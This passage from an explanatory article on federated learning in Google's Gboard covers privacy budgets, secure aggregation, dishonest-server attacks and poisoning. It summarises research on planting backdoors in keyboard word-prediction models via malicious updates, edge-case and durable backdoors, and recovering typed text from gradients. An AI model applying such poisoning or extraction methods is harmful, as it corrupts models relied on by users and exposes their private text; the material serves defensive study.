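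Suppose someone is 50% confident that your phone contributed to a model, and then studies the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.994, then $e^\varepsilon$ is about 2.7, and their confidence can rise to at most about 73% (ignoring $\delta$). If $\varepsilon$ is 13.69, then $e^\varepsilon$ is about 880,000, and the formal guarantee allows their confidence to rise above 99.999%.

Xu and Zhang call a budget of 1 strong and a budget of 10 reasonable. The definition alone makes it hard to see why 10 is reasonable, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. A better argument for 10 is that the definition describes the worst possible attack, and research on privacy audits suggests that models may leak less than that. McMahan and Thakurta also argue that training with even a very large budget is a substantial step forward, because the method has to limit the model's sensitivity to any one user. Their argument works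 well for write authority, because clipping and the cap limit each phone's influence whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

People typing Portuguese got both the strongest and the weakest of these guarantees. The models for Brazil and for Latin American Spanish each reached 0.994, while Portugal's reached 13.69. Brazil's model trained for 2,000 rounds, with more than 12,000 phones in each. Because each phone could take part in at most two rounds, this required at least 12 million phones, far more than Portugal had. The strength of a typist's guarantee therefore depends heavily on how many other people type the same language in the same region.

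Each model's guarantee also covers only one training run. If a phone helps train several models, its owner's total privacy loss can exceed the budget for any one of them. The guarantee is per device, so it is weaker for someone who contributes from both a phone and a tablet. It also depends on Google adding the noise correctly.

### Groups acting together

Differential privacy promises little about people who coordinate. The calculation is simplest with another measure of the privacy budget, $\rho$ (rho), which belongs to a version of differential privacy called zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced it. Suppose that one person can shift a result by at most $s$ and that the operator adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The budget is then

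$$\rho = \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If $k$ people all push in the same direction, they can shift the result by $ks$. Putting $ks$ in place of $s$ gives

$$\frac{(ks)^2}{2\sigma^2} = k^2\rho$$

Bun and Steinke proved that $k^2\rho$ is a bound for a group of $k$ under any zCDP method, and that no smaller bound holds with Gaussian noise. The English model that Google tested in its newer system in 2026 had $\rho = 0.215$, a strong guarantee by Gboard's standards. For groups, the bound grows as follows.

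| Phones acting together | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.215 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 28 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 66 |

The last column uses a simple conversion from Bun and Steinke, $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$. Google's own accounting is more precise and gives slightly lower values for a single phone. But two phones already raise the budget to about 10, the level that Xu and Zhang call reasonable. For ten phones, the bound is $e^{66}$, a 29-digit number, so the guarantee excludes practically nothing.

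Clipping still limits what ten phones can do to a keyboard model. Even if all ten landed in the same cohort of 6,500, their combined effect on the average would be at most $10C/n$, or about 0.15% of $C$. This limit grows in proportion to the number of phones, while $\rho$ grows with the square of that number. An attacker with 0.01% of the phones can expect about 0.01% of the places in each cohort, and can contribute no more than $C$ for each place. Experiments are needed to determine how much accuracy he could destroy with that share, because the privacy guarantee gives no useful bound for a group of a thousand.

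The clipping bound therefore does little to restrain anyone unless each phone costs money. Clipping makes a person's influence roughly proportional to the number of phones they control, and attestation means they have to pay for each one.

None of these controls measures the quality of a contribution. A small update that teaches the keyboard a common misspelling goes through unchanged, while a large one from a careful writer with an unusual vocabulary may shrink to a quarter of its size. Zhang and colleagues want Gboard's models to learn patterns that many people type and to ignore content unique to one person. That works well for most people, but a family with a rare surname will probably have to keep correcting the keyboard.

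The controls also cannot distinguish a popular expression from an organised campaign. If a thousand teenagers start using a new slang word, the keyboard should learn it. But if someone programs a thousand phones to type a brand name in the same kinds of sentences, the updates from those phones may look much like the teenagers' updates, and clipping, caps and noise will treat both the same way.

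## Hiding each contribution from the operator

Noise protects people from anyone who studies the finished model, but Google's server adds it only after the updates arrive. Until then, anyone able to read an update could see what one phone sent. An update is a list of numbers, but researchers have recovered typed messages from updates to Gboard's own model.

### What an update can reveal

A next-word model learns by making the words its user typed more likely, so each update carries traces of those words. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues acknowledged in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) that someone who inspected a person's latest update could sometimes learn individual words that person had typed.

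In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted the next-word model from the Gboard app, trained it on sets of 16 to 256 short text messages from a public collection, and tried to recover the messages from the resulting updates. They recovered the words in the model's 9,502-word vocabulary with high accuracy, however long it had trained on them, and could often put the words back in order. Reconstructing sentences worked best after 50 or more passes through the data, which is probably more than a phone would make, but a single pass was sometimes enough. Adding noise to the update on the phone gave little protection unless there was enough noise to make the model far less useful.

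Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) think the danger is smaller. Their review, *SoK*, describes attacks that reconstruct training data from updates as "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They point out that many experiments let the client take a single training step on all its data, whereas real clients take many smaller steps. They also prove that each extra step makes reconstruction harder. In their own tests, the attacks worked only early in training, and simple measures such as rounding the numbers before sending them defended against the attacks effectively.

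But most of the attacks in that review targeted images, and attacks on text have improved since. *DAGER* (2024) reports exact recovery of whole batches of up to 128 text sequences from the gradients of large language models (a gradient is the raw result of one training step). *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that researchers have underestimated the threat to language models because few had tested it under practical conditions.

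Both sides may be right about the systems they studied. An image classifier learns to output a label, such as "cat", which reveals little about the photograph. A keyboard model learns to output the words its user typed, which is why Suliman and Leith could recover words even after many training steps. Keyboards are therefore among the worse cases for leakage.

### Masks that cancel

The server needs only the sum of the updates to train the model. Secure aggregation gives it that sum while hiding the individual updates. In the protocol that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Each phone's message then looks random, but the masks cancel out when the server adds all the messages.

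In a small example, three clients have the values 7, 12 and 5. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100, so 96 + 25 gives 21 and 5 − 58 gives 47. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 31, clients 1 and 3 share 58, and clients 2 and 3 share 44. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask.

| Client | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
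| 1 | 7 | + 31 + 58 | 96 |
| 2 | 12 | − 31 + 44 | 25 |
| 3 | 5 | − 58 − 44 | 3 |
| Sum | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The server receives 96, 25 and 3, which add up to 124, or 24 modulo 100, the correct total. It can't infer anything about client 1's value from the message 96, because every value from 0 to 99 would produce 96 with some mask, and all masks are equally likely. Taking the remainder matters because, with ordinary addition, a very large message would suggest a large value.

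In general, client $u$ has a value $x_u$, shares a mask $s_{u,v}$ with each other client $v$, and sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

where $R$ is a number large enough to hold the final sum. A real update has thousands or millions of parameters, and the phone masks each of them in this way.

Phones can't contact each other directly, so they must agree on their masks through the server without letting it learn them. They do this with Diffie-Hellman key agreement, a standard method from 1970s cryptography. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Client 1 picks a secret number, 9, and publishes the remainder of $5^9$ after division by 23, which is 11. Client 2 picks 3 and publishes the remainder of $5^3$, which is 10. Client 1 then raises client 2's public number to its own secret power, and client 2 does the reverse:

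$$10^9 \equiv 20 \pmod{23} \qquad\qquad 11^3 \equiv 20 \pmod{23}$$

Both phones arrive at 20. The server has relayed 11 and 10. Real systems use enormous numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the shared number from public ones that large. Each phone then uses the shared number as the seed for a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Two phones can therefore share a mask for a million parameters after exchanging only short keys.

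### When a phone drops out

Suppose client 3 loses its connection after agreeing on its masks but before sending its message. The server adds 96 and 25 and gets 21, although the other two clients' values sum to 19. The masks 58 and 44 are still in the total because client 3 never subtracted them.

If the server asked clients 1 and 2 for the masks they shared with client 3, client 2 might drop out before answering, and the server would then have to ask about client 2's masks too, and so on. The 2017 protocol avoids this chain by preparing for dropouts before anyone sends an update. Each phone splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every phone in the cohort. The shares pass through the server encrypted. Any $t$ of them are enough to rebuild the key, while $t-1$ reveal nothing about it.

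This technique, Shamir's secret sharing, is easiest to see with a threshold of two. Suppose client 3's key is 42. It draws a line that starts at a height of 42 and rises by a random amount, say 17, at each step. The heights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 59, 76 and 93, and these are the shares. Anyone with two of them can draw the line and trace it back to 42. One share alone fits a line from any starting height. (The real scheme works modulo a large prime number, and uses curves instead of straight lines when the threshold is higher.)

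When client 3 disappears, clients 1 and 2 send the server their shares of its key. The server rebuilds the key, recalculates the masks 58 and 44, and subtracts them:

$$21 - 58 - 44 = -81 \equiv 19 \pmod{100}$$

This gives the right answer but creates a new danger. Client 3's message might only have been slow. If it arrives a moment later, the server has the message, 3, and both of the masks that hid its value:

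$$3 + 58 + 44 = 105 \equiv 5 \pmod{100}$$

The server now has client 3's value. A dishonest server could get it even without a slow connection, by receiving the message on time and claiming that the phone had dropped out.

For this reason, each phone also adds a second mask that it keeps private. If these private masks are 20, 65 and 81, the three messages become 16, 90 and 84. Each phone generates its private mask from a random seed and splits the seed into shares, as it does with its key. At the end of the round, the surviving phones help the server remove the private masks of phones that reported and the pairwise masks of phones that did not. An honest phone never hands over both kinds of share for the same phone.

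If client 3 drops out, the server adds 16 and 90 to get 6, then removes the private masks of clients 1 and 2 and the two leftover pairwise masks:

$$6 - 20 - 65 - 58 - 44 = -181 \equiv 19 \pmod{100}$$

If client 3's message of 84 now arrives late, the server can remove 58 and 44, which leaves 86. That is client 3's value plus a private mask the server cannot rebuild, so the value could still be anything.

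### How many phones must survive

The threshold $t$ determines how many phones can drop out before the round fails, and also whether a dishonest server could read a single phone's update. In a cohort of 1,000, the server could tell half the phones that client 3 had dropped out and the other half that it had survived. With a threshold of 500, it could then collect enough shares of each kind to read client 3's update.

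Setting the threshold $t$ to 501 prevents this. The phones sign the list of survivors that the server sends them and release their shares only after seeing at least $t$ signatures on the same list. If each phone signs just one list, two conflicting lists cannot both collect 501 signatures from 1,000 phones.

Some phones might work with the server, though, and sign both lists. If there are $n$ phones and $n_C$ of them collude, Bonawitz and colleagues show in the 2017 paper that the threshold must satisfy

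$$2t > n + n_C$$

With 1,000 phones, a threshold of 667 protects against 333 colluding phones. The sum then includes at least 334 phones that are not colluding, and the round can still finish if up to 333 phones drop out. A higher threshold would protect against more colluders but allow fewer dropouts.

These guarantees hide a value only among the other honest values in the sum. In the three-client example, if client 1, whose value is 7, learns that the total is 24, it can work out that the other two values add up to 17. Clients 1 and 2 together could then work out client 3's value exactly. The protection can be strong with hundreds of phones, but it is weak when three hospitals train a joint model, because each hospital knows its own update and can calculate the average update from successive versions of the model.

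### Costs and cheaper protocols

Hiding an update increases the data each phone must exchange. For about a thousand phones and a million parameters at 16 bits each, the 2017 protocol needed 1.73 times as much communication per phone as sending the update openly. For about 16,000 phones and 17 million parameters, it needed 1.98 times as much.

Computation was a bigger problem for the server. In a test with 1,000 simulated phones and 100,000 parameters, each phone needed about 1.7 seconds of computing. The server needed about 5 seconds if no phones dropped out, but 181 seconds if 10% did and 414 seconds if 30% did. Each missing phone had shared a mask with every remaining phone, so with 100 phones missing the server had to recreate 90,000 pairwise masks. Google's system normally loses 6% to 10% of its phones in a round, so the server would routinely have to do this extra work.

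Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020), in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, reduced this overhead by having each phone exchange masks with only a few others. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues had already suggested this, but noted that if the phones split into separate groups with no masks between them, the masks cancel within each group and the server can compute each group's total. A dishonest server could also choose which phones to declare missing once it knew which phones had exchanged masks with each other. The 2020 design chooses which phones exchange masks in a way that makes these failures very unlikely.

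"Polylogarithmic" in the title means that each phone's work grows far more slowly than the size of the cohort. Bell and colleagues calculated that a version for servers that follow the protocol could handle a billion clients with the same work per client as the 2017 protocol required for a thousand. With 10,000 clients and a partly dishonest server, each client has to communicate with about 300 others (3%). This guarantees that the server can see a client's update only in a sum with at least 5,000 others, even if 5% of the clients are corrupt and another 5% drop out.

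Phones still had to stay connected through several exchanges. Willow, presented at the CRYPTO conference in 2025, removes that requirement for most phones. Each of these phones encrypts its contribution, sends it in a single message, and can then go offline. The server combines the encrypted contributions, and a small committee jointly decrypts the total. Only the committee has to remain available.

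The committee also checks that the server has aggregated correctly, and this work grows with the number of clients. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh et al., 2026) replaces most of it with a short mathematical proof. In tests with 8 million clients, the proof was under 60 kilobytes and took less than a second to verify. The check requires no private information, so an operator could in principle invite outsiders to do it. The paper also closes a gap in Willow's original security proof.

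*OPA* (2024), another protocol in which clients send one message, picks its committee of helpers at random from the clients instead of using a permanent one. The helpers also communicate only once per round. According to *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes another alternative, OPA needs heavier cryptography to do this, and the overhead grows with the size of the model and of the committee.

Cryptographers also disagree about how much these newer protocols guarantee. The abstract for TACITA, a competing protocol, argues that Willow and OPA let the server manipulate the aggregation and can therefore offer differential privacy at best, not full secrecy for each input (International Association for Cryptologic Research [IACR], 2025). This argument helps make the case for TACITA, which itself depends on a trustworthy directory of everyone's public keys. The objection still matters, because an operator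 choosing between protocols needs to know what happens when the server misbehaves as well as how many messages each phone sends.

### What Google shipped

Google took years to bring secure aggregation to its keyboard, Gboard. Suliman and Leith wrote in 2022 that Gboard was not yet using it. According to Zhang and colleagues, Google had trained several Gboard models with it by June 2023. The smallest had about 1,000 parameters and helped decide when to correct a word as the person typed each letter. Google launched that model for English users and found no meaningful change in quality. Google also trained a model of about 1.3 million parameters for triggering autocorrection, and language models of about 3 million.

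In the same month, Google launched a next-word predictor for US English, its first language model to combine secure aggregation with DP-FTRL, the algorithm that adds noise on the server. People picked its suggestions about as often as those of the previous private model, and its privacy budget was much smaller, with $\rho$ at 0.25 instead of 1.31. Under the simple conversion in the previous section, $\varepsilon$ was about 5 instead of about 12.

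Zhang and colleagues attribute that improvement to better pre-training on public text and tighter rules on how often a phone could take part, among other changes. Secure aggregation didn't cause it, because it limits what the server sees during training, while the budget limits what the released model reveals.

Google had prioritized privacy for the released model, which is reasonable for protecting secrets from strangers. But it meant that for years people relied on Google's internal rules, rather than cryptography, to keep individual updates from Google itself.

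### What a dishonest server could do

According to Zhang and colleagues, the protection depends on the server following the protocol, the key exchange working correctly, and enough of the participating phones being honest. Cryptographers call a server "honest but curious" if it follows every step but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server might break the protocol in several ways.

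The server could invent clients. If it ran 999 of the 1,000 phones in a cohort, it could subtract their updates from the total and read the remaining one. Attestation would not protect the person using the remaining phone, because it gives that phone no information about the rest of the cohort.

The server could also tamper with the key exchange. Since it relays every public key, it could send a phone keys it had generated itself and pose as all the other clients. It could then decrypt the shares the phone meant for them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues propose a public directory in which each client can register only its own key. Suliman and Leith reply that in practice the company that runs the training server also runs the directory.

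An even simpler way for the operator to see an individual update would be to use a tiny cohort, because if only one phone takes part, the sum is just that phone's update. Phones can refuse to take part if the list of participants is too short, but the operator sets the minimum.

Finally, the server could send different models to different phones. The basic protocol hides what each phone sends back but does not check that every phone started from the same model. A server can therefore choose models that make one phone's contribution stand out in the sum. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) concludes that secure aggregation, as developers had combined it with federated learning, adds no protection against a malicious server, even with a trustworthy key directory. It recommends making sure that all phones receive the same model.

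Du and colleagues consider malicious servers an unrealistic assumption, because the altered models look so unusual that clients could easily detect them. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a detector that checks a model's parameters for signs of tampering before the phone trains it, and argues that such checks remove the serious threat. *TIGER* (2026) is more careful and says that clients may detect the attacks if they can audit the model or the protocol. That condition matters most for a keyboard, because typists won't inspect a model with millions of parameters themselves. The phone's software would have to do the check, and Google writes the training software for Gboard. Independent researchers could examine that software, as Suliman and Leith examined the model, but they would have to catch a server that might attack only a few phones.

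Secure aggregation protects people against carelessness and later changes of heart, even if they must trust the server for it to work. A server that follows the protocol never holds the individual updates, so a thief who breaks in next month will not find them, and neither will an employee who becomes curious after the round. To read one, somebody would have to change a running system on purpose and in advance. An operator that has already decided to spy could do this, so secure aggregation is poor protection against one. Suliman and Leith go too far when they argue that the need to trust the server makes federated learning redundant, on the grounds that people could just as well trust the server with their data.

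### Noise from the phones

Even an honest server receives the sum of the contributions, which can reveal something about the people who made them. According to Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, the server would learn that at least one person in the group had written a word, but not who. If the word is a rare surname, that may be enough to identify someone. Researchers have also begun to separate sums into their parts. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes a recent method, SOMP, that searches for the few pieces of text that best explain a combined gradient. Such attacks become harder as the gradient combines more text, which is another reason to prefer large cohorts.

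Distributed differential privacy adds noise before the server sees even the sum. Each phone clips its update, adds a little random noise and sends the result through secure aggregation. If $n$ phones each add independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{n \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sigma$$

Suppose 6,500 phones need to produce total noise of seven times the clipping bound $C$. Each phone then adds noise of only $7C/\sqrt{6500}$, or about $0.09C$, per parameter. That would protect an individual update only weakly if the server could read it. Suliman and Leith found that noise on individual updates had to be very large to help. Secure aggregation avoids this problem by letting the server see only the total, which contains the noise from every phone.

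*Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes how Google used this combination for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that extends a selection to the words it predicts a person wants. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers modulo a fixed limit, so each phone must convert its decimal parameter changes into whole numbers. Careless rounding can make an update much larger in magnitude, which forces the phones to add more noise. Google's engineers therefore had the phones scale and randomly rotate the update before rounding it, and then add whole-number noise. With 12 bits per parameter, the models were as accurate as when the server added the noise.

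With an $\varepsilon$ in the hundreds, the formal guarantee ruled out almost nothing. The engineers also tested how strongly the models memorised distinctive examples, and found that the noise cut memorisation by more than half. That is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of test on one model.

Zhang and colleagues write that this noise adds a layer of protection "even against a malicious server". Hartmann and Kairouz are more cautious, warning that such a server could manipulate the key exchange or fill the cohort with fake phones that add no noise. The budget $\rho$ is inversely proportional to $\sigma^2$, so $\rho$ doubles if half of the phones add no noise and is ten times as large if 90% add none.

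### What the operator still decides

Secure aggregation prevents the operator's staff from seeing what a particular phone sent. It also makes that phone's contribution hard to single out for special treatment, but the server can no longer screen updates one at a time for malicious changes. The 2017 protocol does not check whether a phone's values are within a sensible range, so a phone could send double its real update unnoticed.

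The protocol also limits how the server can combine updates. The server can calculate anything that follows from a sum, including the weighted average used in federated averaging, for which each phone multiplies its update by its number of examples and sends both the result and that number. It can't take the median of the updates or give more weight to those that look useful. But the operator chose to add the updates, and can choose a different rule for the next model.

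A small exception is that the server cannot unmask anything if fewer than $t$ phones complete the round, whatever its operator wants. This doesn't give the phones' owners a collective veto, because the phones run the protocol automatically and the owners don't know what each round is for. If a round fails, the server can also try again with a different cohort. A group of ten hospitals could use the threshold as a veto, since each could decide whether to help unmask a particular result.

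The operator still makes all the other decisions about the task, the training and the release. Google could train its keyboard to promote one company's products even if every user's update were perfectly hidden. Users would keep their messages private from Google while helping to train a model whose purpose they had no part in choosing.

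## Stopping malicious contributions

Even if a server checks that every phone is genuine and caps the size of every update, it can still average in updates from people who want to damage the model. Corrupting a model through contributions to its training is called poisoning. An operator can respond with robust aggregation, which is any rule for combining updates that limits the effect of malicious ones. These rules work well when attackers control a tiny share of the clients and want to make the model worse in general. They are less reliable when attackers want to change how the model responds to a few rare inputs, and some rules also discard updates from honest people whose language is unusual.

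### Kinds of poisoning

Untargeted poisoning aims to make a model less accurate for everyone. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches only 78% to 82% under one. The operator might never notice the attack, because they have no unattacked model to compare it with and would probably assume that 82% was the highest accuracy the model could reach.

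A backdoor is poisoning that shows only on inputs the attacker chose. The model behaves normally on everything else, so it passes ordinary tests. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that labels any car with a racing stripe as a bird, and a keyboard that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker picked. These are semantic backdoors, which unaltered inputs can set off. Other backdoors need an artificial trigger, such as a small white square the attacker adds to a picture. Semantic backdoors are the greater worry for a keyboard, since other people will set them off just by typing.

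For either purpose, attackers who write their updates directly can do more than those who can only feed false data to the normal training program. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. An attacker who writes the update can report any gradient, including values such as 50 that no false data could produce.

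### Rules for combining updates

Suppose seven clients with equal weight send updates for a single parameter. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The other two are attackers, and each sends −10.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Adds the updates and divides by seven | −2.14 |
| Norm bounding, with a bound of 1.5 | Shrinks any update longer than 1.5 to that length, then averages | 0.29 |
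| Median | Sorts the updates and takes the middle one | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean, two from each end | Drops the two largest and two smallest updates, then averages the rest | 0.9 |
| Krum | Keeps only the update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours | 1.0 |

Under plain averaging, the parameter moves in the wrong direction because the attackers' total of −20 outweighs the honest clients' total of +5. Norm bounding, which is clipping used as a defence, reduces each attacker's −10 to −1.5. The average is then (5 − 3)/7, or about +0.29, so the parameter moves in the right direction.

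In a real model, the server takes the median or the trimmed mean separately for each parameter, whereas Krum compares whole updates. If the server allows for two attackers among seven clients, it adds up the distances from each update to its four nearest neighbours. For the update of 1.0, the total is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, the smallest of the seven. An attacker's update is right beside the other attacker's, but its next three neighbours are honest updates more than 10 away, so its total is 32.7. Krum keeps only the update with the smallest total, while a variant, Multi-Krum, selects several and averages them.

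Norm bounding gives the worst result of the four defences here, but the attackers make up 29% of the clients. In a cohort of 6,500 phones, an attacker who controlled 0.1% of all phones would have about six. If the other 6,494 updates average 1.0 and each of the six attackers sends the most the bound allows, the result is

$$\frac{6{,}494 \times 1.0 + 6 \times (-1.5)}{6{,}500} = 0.998$$

Without a bound, the same six phones could each send −10,000 and pull the average down to −8.23. When attackers are this rare, a bound stops them from outweighing everyone else, without the server having to identify them.

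Trimming and Krum require the operator to guess the number of attackers. If the server in the small example had trimmed only one update from each end, one of the −10s would have remained and the result would have been −1.24. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that guessing too low can make the error arbitrarily large. ("Byzantine" clients are ones that may send anything at all.) Guessing too high also has a cost. With $n$ clients, $f$ actual attackers and an allowance for $\hat f$ of them, they showed that the worst-case squared error, relative to the variance of the honest updates, is at least

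$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

If all 100 clients are honest and the operator allows for 10 attackers, this minimum is 10/90, or 0.11. If the operator allows for 40, it is 40/60, or 0.67. So an operator that guards against more attackers accepts a less accurate result, even if there are no attackers.

### What a phone network has to withstand

Earlier researchers had argued that a single malicious client could stop a model from learning at all if the server used plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested that claim under conditions closer to those in a real network of phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such a network and had an interest in the result. The tests focused on the limits already described, 0.1% of clients for poisoned data and 0.01% for manipulated updates.

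The simulations of phone networks had between 1,000 and 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. The researchers trained models to recognise handwritten characters (a dataset called FEMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10), and to classify shopping records (Purchase). The introduction to the paper gives these accuracies under plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% manipulate updates |
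|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the losses on FEMNIST. Its results section puts them at about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 points for manipulated updates, but elsewhere the figures are 2 and 10.

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. This overstates its robustness, because they argue in the same paper that a fall of 3 to 7 points would be significant for a commercial service, and in this table manipulated updates caused falls of 9 or 10 points on two of the three datasets.

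The results for robust rules are much stronger. At the shares of compromised clients the researchers consider realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. In most settings the loss stayed below 1 point even when 1% of clients were compromised. Norm bounding protected the models about as well as the other two rules and took far less computing. Multi-Krum requires the server to compare every pair of updates in full, which means about 21 million comparisons for a cohort of 6,500. But in one long test, where 0.1% of clients manipulated their updates over 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by up to 5 points under norm bounding and not at all under the other two rules.

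The study also measured each rule's accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR10, with 1,000 clients holding different kinds of data, averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%. Multi-Krum reached 86.2% and the median 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%. An operator who adopted Krum as a precaution would lose about 40 percentage points, four times the largest loss in the table above.

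A cap on the number of examples per client was enough to make the strongest data-poisoning attacks much weaker. In those attacks, each compromised client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 false examples, while honest clients had around 20 to 50 each.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the resilience of plain averaging partly to client sampling, which leaves many rounds without an attacker, but this explanation does not carry over to Gboard. If 0.01% of all clients are compromised, an attacker takes part in about 0.5% of rounds with 50 clients each, but in about 48% of rounds with 6,500, the cohort size in the example of the thousand phones. The researchers also found that larger cohorts make manipulated updates more damaging under plain averaging, because a single huge update can undo the learning so far. A system of Gboard's size therefore depends on its bound on the size of each update.

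For organisations, the study tested only poisoned data, which had no effect even under plain averaging. The researchers dismissed manipulated updates because banks and hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, so an attacker would have to break into one of them and stay there. That seems reasonable for an outside attacker, though the study didn't test it. The argument is weaker if the attacker is a member of the consortium, and the researchers acknowledge that a strong enough financial incentive could lead members to break their contracts.

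### Backdoors on rare inputs

Shejwalkar and colleagues left backdoors out of their main study in 2021. Earlier experiments on backdoors had looked alarming. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated word prediction with 80,000 participants, and only 8 had to manipulate their updates to make the model give the attacker's word half the time. That is 0.01% of participants, exactly the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic. With poisoned data alone, the attack needed 400 participants, or 0.5%, five times the realistic share for that kind of attack. In another test, one attacker who took part in a single round made the shared model respond to the backdoor every time.

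Those attackers succeeded by enlarging their updates until they replaced the shared model. Limiting the size of each update, known as norm bounding, prevents this. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), a study co-written by Google researchers, tested norm bounding with a little added noise and found that these defences reduced the attacks' success. The attacks' success also depended heavily on the share of participants who were attackers.

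*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated this kind of test on several tasks, with mixed results. For handwritten characters, the backdoor worked about 88% of the time without a defence and 16% of the time with a bound and noise, while accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. For word prediction on Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time under a bound. For judging whether a tweet was positive or negative, the backdoor worked 43% of the time with a bound and 35% with both. Part of the difference may come from the choice of bound, which has to suit each model. Adding more noise can also make the model less accurate. When each client added enough to give itself a formal privacy guarantee, accuracy on the handwriting task fell to 62%.

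Backdoors are hardest to stop when they target inputs that honest clients almost never have. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues call these edge-case backdoors in *Attack of the Tails* (2020). In their experiments, attackers made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, a sentiment model treat positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, and a word predictor finish sentences about Athens with unflattering words. Attackers who made up 0.5% to 1% of the clients could do this despite norm bounding, added noise, Krum or Multi-Krum.

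The calculation with six attackers among 6,500 phones shows why rare inputs are different. It assumed that all 6,494 honest phones pushed the parameter the other way. Suppose instead that the parameter affects only what the keyboard suggests after one unusual phrase, and that four honest people in the cohort have typed that phrase. The other honest phones have no reason to move the parameter, so the average is

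$$\frac{4 \times 1.0 + 6 \times (-1.5)}{6{,}500} \approx -0.0008$$

This step is tiny, but it is in the direction the attackers want. Repeated over 2,000 rounds, such steps would add up to about −1.5. Real parameters affect many phrases at once, so honest updates would usually counteract the attack more than they do in this example. Even with a bound, though, attackers need to outnumber only the people who type the phrase.

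Wang and colleagues also give theoretical reasons for pessimism. Many models are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer. They proved that, under mild conditions, any such model is also vulnerable to backdoors, and that finding a backdoor is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Detection may still be possible for a particular keyboard model, and they acknowledge that some defence might yet stop their attacks.

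A backdoor can keep working after the attacker stops contributing. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) designed malicious updates to keep working despite the honest updates that would follow. In one experiment with norm bounding as the defence, 100 of 20,000 contributions (0.5%) were malicious, all in the first 500 rounds. When training ended, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an older attack. They report that their method does not break other defences, and they chose norm bounding because companies widely use it.

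In these two studies the attacker controlled around 0.5% of participants or more, so they do not prove that someone with 0.01% of phones could plant a lasting backdoor in a bounded keyboard model. The 2021 study does not rule this out, because it measured overall accuracy, which a backdoor leaves almost unchanged. An operator can therefore be fairly confident that a few hijacked phones won't ruin its keyboard, but has much weaker grounds for thinking that they couldn't alter what the keyboard suggests after one politician's name.

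### Attacks that adapt to the defence

How robust a rule looks depends on which attacks its designers tried. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, object that researchers usually test a defence on its own against a handful of attacks, and rarely check whether one built for manipulated updates also handles poisoned data. They built a common test bench with 15 attacks and 17 defences. In their account, malicious clients in early attacks sent random noise or reversed updates, which rules such as Krum and the median can handle. In later attacks, the malicious updates stay within the normal variation among honest clients. In one of these, the malicious clients copy an honest client's update, which gives that client's data extra influence. A filter would have trouble catching this because the copied update is legitimate.

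The seven-client example shows that an attacker may lose little by blending in. If the two attackers had sent 0.7 instead of −10, the median and the trimmed mean would both still be 0.9. The damage would be the same, but an engineer looking through the updates would see nothing odd.

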